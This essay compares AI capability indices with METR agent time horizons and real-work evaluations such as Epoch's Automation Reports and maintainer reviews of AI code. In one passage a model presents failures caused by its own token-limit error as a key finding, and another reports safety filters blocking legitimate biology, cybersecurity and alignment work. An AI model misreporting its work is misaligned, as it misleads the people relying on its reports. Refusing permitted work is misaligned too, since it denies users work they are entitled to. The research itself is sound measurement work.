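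Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts the reported doubling without questioning it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Because progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as research labour, Cotra estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace, and notes that employees informally report a factor of about twelve. The similarity of these figures gives the doubling some support, although people's estimates of their own productivity are not very reliable.

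None of this shows that agents are gaining on question answering. Anthropic's index combines agentic and question-answering benchmarks, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes these benchmarks as mostly internal, so outsiders can't separate the two kinds. Despite the index's fast growth, METR found that AI on its own was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

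### Index points and doublings have no common unit

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose from 150 to 166, an increase of 11%, while METR's time horizon grew about twelvefold. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so its percentage increase is meaningless and can't be compared with the growth in time horizon. On the scale Epoch AI first used, where GPT-5 scored 2.65, the same gain would be about 25%.

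Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the ECI has a more basic problem than its zero point. Equal steps on the index are equal only because the formula assumes a logistic curve. On that curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes nearly five times as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two gains take the same amount. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fit the scores about equally well (R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line), so the ranking of AI models is much clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

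Hours aren't a natural unit of ability either. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, because a slightly harder problem can take them many times as long. The logarithm of the horizon would then track ability more closely. It is also nearly linear in the share of METR's tasks that a model passes, which rises by about six percentage points each time the horizon doubles. On this view, the ECI's gentle line and the time horizon's steep curve show nearly the same trend on different scales.

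The claim that agents are improving faster than indices is meaningful only with a conversion between index points and doublings. One such conversion is about four points per doubling, and its stability over time suggests that neither is improving faster than the other. But a different curve in the ECI's formula would stretch some parts of the scale more than others and could make the conversion drift.

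If models reach expert level on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, that date is the same on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Lewis's objection therefore doesn't apply to a lag measured in months, although the lag still depends on which experts are chosen.

Lewis also doubts that the 2024 speed-up was entirely real. Benchmarks released since the start of that year have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so a given gain in ability moves their scores further. The statistical model is meant to correct for this, but it can only do so if every benchmark follows the same type of curve. METR's suite poses a similar problem, because its easiest quarter is mostly single-step tasks and the rest is mostly longer work. On a 20-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 67%.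 Steady progress could therefore look like acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks. WeirdML, which stayed the same kind of test throughout, showed no speed-up.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks may really be steeper and the model may be correcting for that properly. But if the suspicion is right, the index and the time horizon sped up together partly because both began using tests that suit reasoning models. Their agreement would be weaker evidence that agents and question answering have improved at the same rate.

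### Indices that now contain agent tasks

An evaluator can also close the gap accidentally by adding agent tasks to the index. Artificial Analysis has changed its Intelligence Index a great deal in this respect.

| Version | Date | Agent tasks in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | February 2025 | None of seven evaluations |
| 3 | September 2025 | Two of ten, one in a command-line terminal and one in customer service |
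| 4 | January 2026 | A separate category with a quarter of the weight, plus terminal tasks under coding |
| 5.0.1 | 2026 | Terminal tasks alone count for 10% |

Version 4 also dropped three older tests on which the best models were scoring very high, including MMLU-Pro and the AIME mathematics contest. An index score from early 2025 therefore summarizes answers to questions and short coding problems, while a score from 2026 also partly measures autonomy, which is the ability the index might be used to predict.

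Suppose a model generation raises question-answering scores from 80% to 90% and agent scores from 20% to 50%. The gap between agent scores and an index made only of questions narrows from 60 points to 40. If the evaluator also changes the index to an equal mix of questions and agent tasks, its new value is 70% and the gap appears to be only 20 points, so half of the apparent 40-point narrowing comes from the change to the index.

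The ECI has changed more gradually. Ho and colleagues built it from 38 benchmarks in 2025, and by August 2026 it had about 50, according to Lewis. Many of the benchmarks created since 2024 test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, and the data behind the index include agent tests such as SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. Adding them shifts what counts as general ability towards the new subjects. It doesn't lower every model's score, as it would in a plain average, because the formula accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. But a model that is unusually good at coding will rise on the index when difficult coding tests are added, even if the model hasn't changed.

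Epoch AI's mathematics index is the best available check, because it contains problems with definite answers and no long agent tasks. It started rising faster in 2024, as did METR's time horizon, so the matching acceleration isn't simply a result of agent tests entering the ECI. The check is imperfect because three of the index's four main sources date from 2024 or later and have steeper slopes than the older one. A cleaner comparison would give every leading model since 2023 the same questions and agent tasks. That is difficult because the models of 2026 have mostly saturated the questions easy enough to separate those of 2023.

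## Experiments on why agents fall short of their question-answering scores

Index scores and time horizons have risen together since 2023, but that correlation can't explain why the same model does worse on long tasks than on questions. To find the cause, researchers change one factor at a time, such as where the model gets its facts, how many steps the task has, or how much the model has been trained to take actions.

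### The same arithmetic with the facts hidden

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) moves the facts in GSM8K school mathematics problems from the prompt to a database. In one problem, the model must work out how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. The ordinary version includes the prices and discounts in the prompt. In the agent version, the model sees only the question and must find the facts, each in a separate document, by searching a database of about 32,000 documents and paging through the results. The researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved when it had the right documents, so the arithmetic should be easy for any recent model.

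GPT-5 lost about 33 percentage points in the agent version and DeepSeek-V3 lost up to 80, so both must solve nearly all the problems when given the facts. The drops in the table for the other models are based on the same assumption, so they are slightly too large for any model that also misses some ordinary problems.

| Model | Accuracy as an agent | Approximate drop | Tool calls per problem | Searches that return to an earlier topic |
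|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 32 points | 13.3 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 33 | 10.0 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 44 | 7.4 | 16% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 47 | 7.2 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 62 | 2.9 | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 63 | 5.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 75 | 1.9 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 77 | 1.9 | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 80 | 2.1 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 81 | 0.9 | 0% |
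| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 81 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 87 | 2.1 | 4% |

Some of the drop comes from the database, not the models. Twelve percent of the problems were not solved by any model. Shrinking the database to a sixteenth of its size raised o3's score from 68% to 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 25% to 54%. A weaker search engine lowered o3's score to 56%.

The researchers identify the skill as revisiting, which means going back to a topic after searching for something else. In the Kelly problem, o3 searched the financial records, found nothing useful, tried another topic, then returned with different wording and found Becky's discount. Models that revisit more are more accurate, but this could just mean that good agents search more, since a model that searches once has nothing to revisit. To test this, the researchers changed how models searched. Making Kimi K2 search about 25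 times instead of five raised its accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Giving Qwen3-235B a "revisit" tool raised its accuracy from 19% to 46%, although the tool runs the same search as before and differs only in its instructions.

Qwen did almost as well (42%) with a tool labelled for exploring new topics, so revisiting may matter less than the correlation suggests. Llama 4 Maverick got worse with the revisit tool, probably because it mostly stopped giving its answer in the required format. But Qwen could evidently already search and do the calculations, and changing its instructions recovered a third of its loss. That part of the gap comes from elicitation, like the improvement Claude 3.5 Sonnet got from a better scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, and developers can close it quickly.

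### How small errors add up

Even an agent that searches well has to get many steps right. As in the earlier example of a fifty-step task, an agent that gets each step right independently with probability p, and can't repair a mistake, finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) when p is close to 1.

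| Accuracy per step | Steps survived with 50% probability | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of the tasks it can do. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% adds only one correct answer on a 200-question test, but it lets the agent do tasks twice as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that task length can therefore keep growing exponentially even as the gains per step shrink. The same progress can look slow on a short test and fast on METR's graph of task length.

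They also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they couldn't reason before answering, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

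One reason is that a model's earlier mistakes make it more likely to make others. When the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further the more wrong answers they inserted. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and when the text contains many mistakes, another mistake is a plausible continuation. Larger models performed better in long conversations but were still susceptible to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were not susceptible, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

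Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six without it. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 needs an accuracy of 99.99% per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%. A gap of under 0.2 points on a short test becomes an eighteenfold gap in length. (An agent with a command line would just write a program to add the numbers, so these lengths say little about real work.)

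Reasoning does not remove every effect of length, though. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, worked through a chain of small calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens. A step can therefore be harder in a long task than on its own, and a test of single steps would miss this.

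### Ord's half-life and the evidence against it

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% time horizon h as its half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

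Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord thought this pattern would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

The model has only one adjustable number and fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter as long. The model also doesn't fit human success rates. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate implies 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

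In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaced the constant rate with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which changes t/h in the exponent to (t/h)^k. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Agents had a k of about 0.6 and humans about 0.37. At k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under a constant rate, but it is less reliable on short tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon can finish tasks of about two minutes 99% of the time, compared with 35 minutes under a constant rate. Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain, because METR's logistic curve fits equally well and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull's.

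The falling failure rate may not be real either. If an agent had a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest, with a constant failure rate within each task, it would succeed on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If the rate were constant across all tasks, success would drop from 45% to 20%. The failure rate would seem to fall only because the tasks differ. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish it from a failure rate that really falls within each task. So the curves don't show whether agents recover from mistakes, and researchers have to look at the runs themselves.

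### Recovery from mistakes

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Errors were therefore far from independent, possibly in part because hard stretches of a task produce several in a row.

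Both assumptions behind the simple formula are therefore false. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, only (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps are fatal. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent that repairs 30% of its errors lasts about 99 steps, and one that repairs 90% lasts 693. An agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs nothing lasts just as long as the latter. Static benchmarks barely test recovery, so two models with the same index score could have very different time horizons.

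Agents' ability to recover from errors depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own errors but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed the errors. Agents using a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers placed agents in 2,250 desktop sessions that had already gone wrong. The agents recognised this at most 44% of the time. *ASIWorld* (2026), a study of agents in a survival simulation, found that most eventually recovered when they got explicit error messages but forgot details when they received no reminder.

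### What training on long tasks changes

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether agents lack practice by training small Qwen3 models on multi-step tasks and comparing their performance before and after. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a task in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual number of turns and with the full number.

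| Task | Quarter of the turns, before → after training | All turns, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake (a grid game) | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| Programming with test results | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| Calling software tools | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

Training helped only when the agent had time to use it. The researchers then put the trained and untrained models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of grid-game situations. It had mainly learned to recover from errors. Right after a deliberately inserted error, it chose better in about two-thirds of cases, and it went on to finish 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

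This is good evidence that agent scores can rise without any improvement in single steps, at least in small models. Some other training algorithms avoided the losses on short runs in the grid game, and varying the number of turns during training largely removed them while keeping the gains on long runs.

However, a single step in a game differs from a science question, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues didn't test the models on benchmarks like GPQA. The nearest comparison is *AgentRL* (2025), which trained models in five agent environments and then tested them on a separate set of tool-calling tasks. Scores improved clearly on tasks with several turns and modestly on those with one. This suggests that training on long tasks carries over only partly to short ones.

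Agents can also learn to recover from errors by imitating example runs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared training on example runs of different lengths. With examples up to four times as long, successes in which the agent made an error and then repaired it rose from 27 to 42. Successes in which it avoided the error altogether also rose, from 42 to 54, so the benefit was not limited to recovery.

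### How far longer runs help

Giving an agent more time is cheaper than retraining it, but it helps only up to a point. Li and colleagues, who had found that static tests of long texts predicted agent scores poorly, also made agents keep working after they tried to stop. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because agents abandoned correct answers. Running several attempts in parallel produced more correct answers, but the agents often failed to identify them.

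Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured when a longer run stops being worthwhile. They gave four agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended, automatically scored problems. As a baseline, they used repeated independent attempts, keeping the best result. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, the best of all n + m is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that the first side wins are n to m. Ten times as many attempts therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, or a lead of 400 Elo points, on any problem.

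Several agents beat this rate early in a run, which shows that they were building on their own work. At the largest budgets, all had fallen below it, so although they were still improving, fresh attempts would have helped more. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat a single long one by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

The best human contestants on shared programming-contest problems kept improving for days and overtook agents that had levelled off within one day. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because choosing the top finishers after the event favours people who improved late. But the original RE-Bench results follow the same pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents had a fourfold lead over experts at two hours, but experts had a twofold lead at 32 hours.

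Organising agents into teams can improve results from the same model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, split 100 agents into ten teams and kept the best team's result, which beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks.

### Which gaps should close

If compounding errors were the only cause, the gap in scores would close as accuracy per step improved. On a 100-step task, raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the difference between the single-step score and the whole-task score from 62 points to 9. Agents would still reach a given score later on long tasks than on short ones, because a task ten times as long requires an error rate ten times lower. At METR's recent pace of one doubling in time horizon every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase takes about a year. This fits the history fairly well, since time horizons have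 kept growing at about the same rate relative to the ECI.

Better recovery from mistakes could also shorten the delay, because it lets agents finish longer tasks but doesn't raise their question-answering scores. The training experiments show that developers can teach agents to recover in environments that reveal mistakes. They give much less reason to expect the gap to close on work such as designing an evaluation, where the agent gets no sign that it has gone wrong.

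Agents have the most trouble with very long projects. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested eventually gained less from building on their earlier work than they would have from starting again, and more computing time alone won't fix that. Unless agents learn to build on their findings over days, as the best contestants did, they could fall behind experts in the second week of a project even if they match them on every question and every two-hour task.

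## Performance on real work compared with index scores

A program scored most of the tasks in the studies above. In a job, the colleague or customer who has to use the result decides whether it is good enough. Epoch AI has tested models against this standard on tasks from its own staff's jobs. METR has asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written code, and has timed people working with AI.

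### Epoch AI's own jobs

In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the set-up of Epoch AI's Automation Reports, published in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

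Epoch AI graded the results with rubrics listing the requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes.

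A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A program that only checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed this work.

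Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with information, while a staff designer given the same task made a simple one. In general, models did best at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models to design evaluations for METR.

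Difficulty operating a computer probably explains only a small part of these results. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The mistakes above were mostly in deciding what to produce.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for the two models in its title and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that top the ECI.

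### Whether the ECI put the models in the right order

Two of the top models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, roughly tied on Epoch AI's work tasks, although Astra scored higher on Epoch's index, the ECI. In October Astra had an ECI of 169 and Fable 5.1 had 166, both slightly higher than when Astra came out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two.

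Several of Epoch AI's tasks involve programming, so the lead in software engineering that Lee reported for Fable 5.1 may explain the tie. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are also too few to detect a small difference. If the gap between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about 12 points. Even a fairly large real difference could then look like a tie.

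The index was a better guide to large differences between models than to small ones, as in the correlations across models. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leading closed models did best. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity.

An index can't show what score a job requires. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), eight points above Fable 5.1, a gain equal to about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Yet neither model met the standard, which Epoch AI could learn only by grading their work.

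### Other employers and other professions

Staff at a single employer, Epoch AI, set the standard for acceptable work. Another company might accept a cluttered chart or care much more about something the rubrics leave out. Agents' Last Exam (2026) and OpenAI's GDPval are meant to cover a wider range of professional work.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) criticises both benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, a US government classification of occupations. It argues that many tasks don't justify the price of the best models, so a test of frontier progress should concentrate on fields where those models are worth paying for. The paper's own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, software engineering and AI self-improvement. It leaves out industries such as government and real estate. This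 is a reasonable way to compare expensive models, but a broad sample like that of Agents' Last Exam is better for measuring how much ordinary work AI can do.

GDPx scores are low. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the benchmark came out on November 1. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had 10.9%. If each of the 206 tasks is scored as pass or fail, a score near 20% has a 95% margin of error of about five points, so Astra's lead over Fable could be due to chance. Kan and colleagues report that Astra came first despite being poor at software engineering, and that safety filters lowered the top two models' scores by sometimes blocking work in biology, cybersecurity and alignment.

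Some older results show a much wider gap between tests and paid work. Foundation's Edge, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues, cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent could automate 2.5% of the work and GPT-5 1.7%, although GPT-5 scored 57 to 58% on a set of cognitive tests. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in another 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

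Epoch AI has also tested whether agents can discover a new machine-learning method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from this test, InnovationEval. It compares the agents' methods with one from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model trains itself on its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain in performance, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

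This comparison is demanding because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and most researchers would probably also fail to find a method this good on a fixed budget. A group of researchers working on the same problem with the same budget would be a fairer standard. Even so, 15% is far below what the same generation of models achieves on engineering problems with a known goal, where they often beat the human reference solution.

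### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare automatic scoring with professional judgment of the same work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it was, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality.

METR (2025) suggested that this helped explain why AI tools of that period slowed experienced developers down, even though many of their tasks took about an hour and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about that length. METR's staff had reviewed the code and tested only one model, so a larger study with outside reviewers was the obvious next step.

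METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

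The tests passed 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 95 changes and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The average pass rate across the five models was 56%. The maintainers would have accepted changes for only about 21% of the problems, or about 37% of the changes that passed the tests.

The reviewers were also strict with human-written changes, approving only 68% of 47 that the projects had accepted in the past. Dividing the 37% approval rate for AI changes that pass the tests by 68% gives about 55%, so after adjusting for strict reviewing, maintainers would still reject a little under half of those AI changes. METR reports this as a gap of 24.2 percentage points between the tests' scores and the maintainers' scores, on a scale where human-written changes score 100% on both. The standard error is 2.7 points, and the 95% interval is about 19 to 30 points.

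That interval leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human changes, the true approval rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would make the gap between about 18 and 30 points, still large at either end.

Some rejections were for untidy code or for not following the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke something else or didn't solve the original problem despite passing the tests. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 (61 changes versus 60), but METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

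METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. Better instructions could probably fix many of the style problems. However, METR was lenient in other ways, because it removed leftover debugging files before the review and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

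Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but valid solution can fail. To check for this, METR asked maintainers to review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. With such a small sample, the true share of such problems might be as high as 19%, but METR's correction for them barely changed the results.

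It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Scores from human review rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with a gap that is growing or shrinking. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the results can't show how often maintainers would accept a current model's code.

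### Timing people who work with AI

An agent's work can be useful even if somebody has to correct it. To measure this, researchers compare how long people take with different kinds of help. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had thought it was making them faster. METR (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

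A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the results METR (2026) published in February.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
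| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect. But METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

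A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on three tasks in ten and by 5% on the rest, and all tasks normally take equally long. The average saving is 21.5%, but if developers hold back every task in the first group, the measured saving will be only 5%. The actual bias in METR's data was smaller because most developers and tasks were not affected, but METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how large the saving was.

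Timing tasks became harder as developers began using agents. A developer who runs three agents at once and finishes three tasks in an hour could record either an hour or 20 minutes for each task. Some developers also did unrelated work while waiting for the agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes the findings as evidence that newer models speed developers up materially, but calls the method unreliable from now on.

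METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot designed so that no one had to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

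Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working alone. It also measures time, not the quality of the final result. If the improvement to the script grows with the square root of the time spent, and Fable's users progress along the same curve 1.8 times as fast, their improvement in the same time is only about 1.3 times as large.

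The task also suits AI. It closely resembles Optimise LLM Foundry, the RE-Bench problem on which Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the human reference solution, and anyone can check progress by timing the script. The speed-up might be much smaller for a researcher choosing which experiment to run. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

Trials like these are a useful check on broader estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI assistance. However, much of the evidence again concerns work with clear answers.

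### Progress below a fixed standard

Models can be improving even when evaluations repeatedly find that none can yet do the job, because the share of fully acceptable results can stay low and then jump, as it did for complete replication. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets 65% of them on average meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 80%, it meets all ten 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the task will miss several at once, so the jump would probably be less sharp.

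Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Checking only whether AI had matched the top players at the highest difficulty would have shown no change over those six months.

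Models have also improved at real work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job with models, and they failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and dropped it from the Automation Reports. Dropping it lowered the scores. If the chart task had stayed in and scored 100%, with all tasks weighted equally, Fable's average would have been about 68% instead of 65%.

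METR's maintainers accepted barely more of Claude Opus 4's code changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the code had improved. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, and their only problem was poor style, which is usually much easier to fix.

The value of this progress to an employer depends on how long it takes to find and fix the remaining mistakes. If an employee needs three hours to check and repair an AI's attempt at an eight-hour task, the attempt saves five hours even though it fails the standard. A mistake like Astra's token limit is harder to find because the report looks complete, so the reader has to examine the experiment itself. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, a rise from 65% to 80% of requirements met saves very little time. Epoch AI could measure this by timing its employees as they bring each model's output up to standard.
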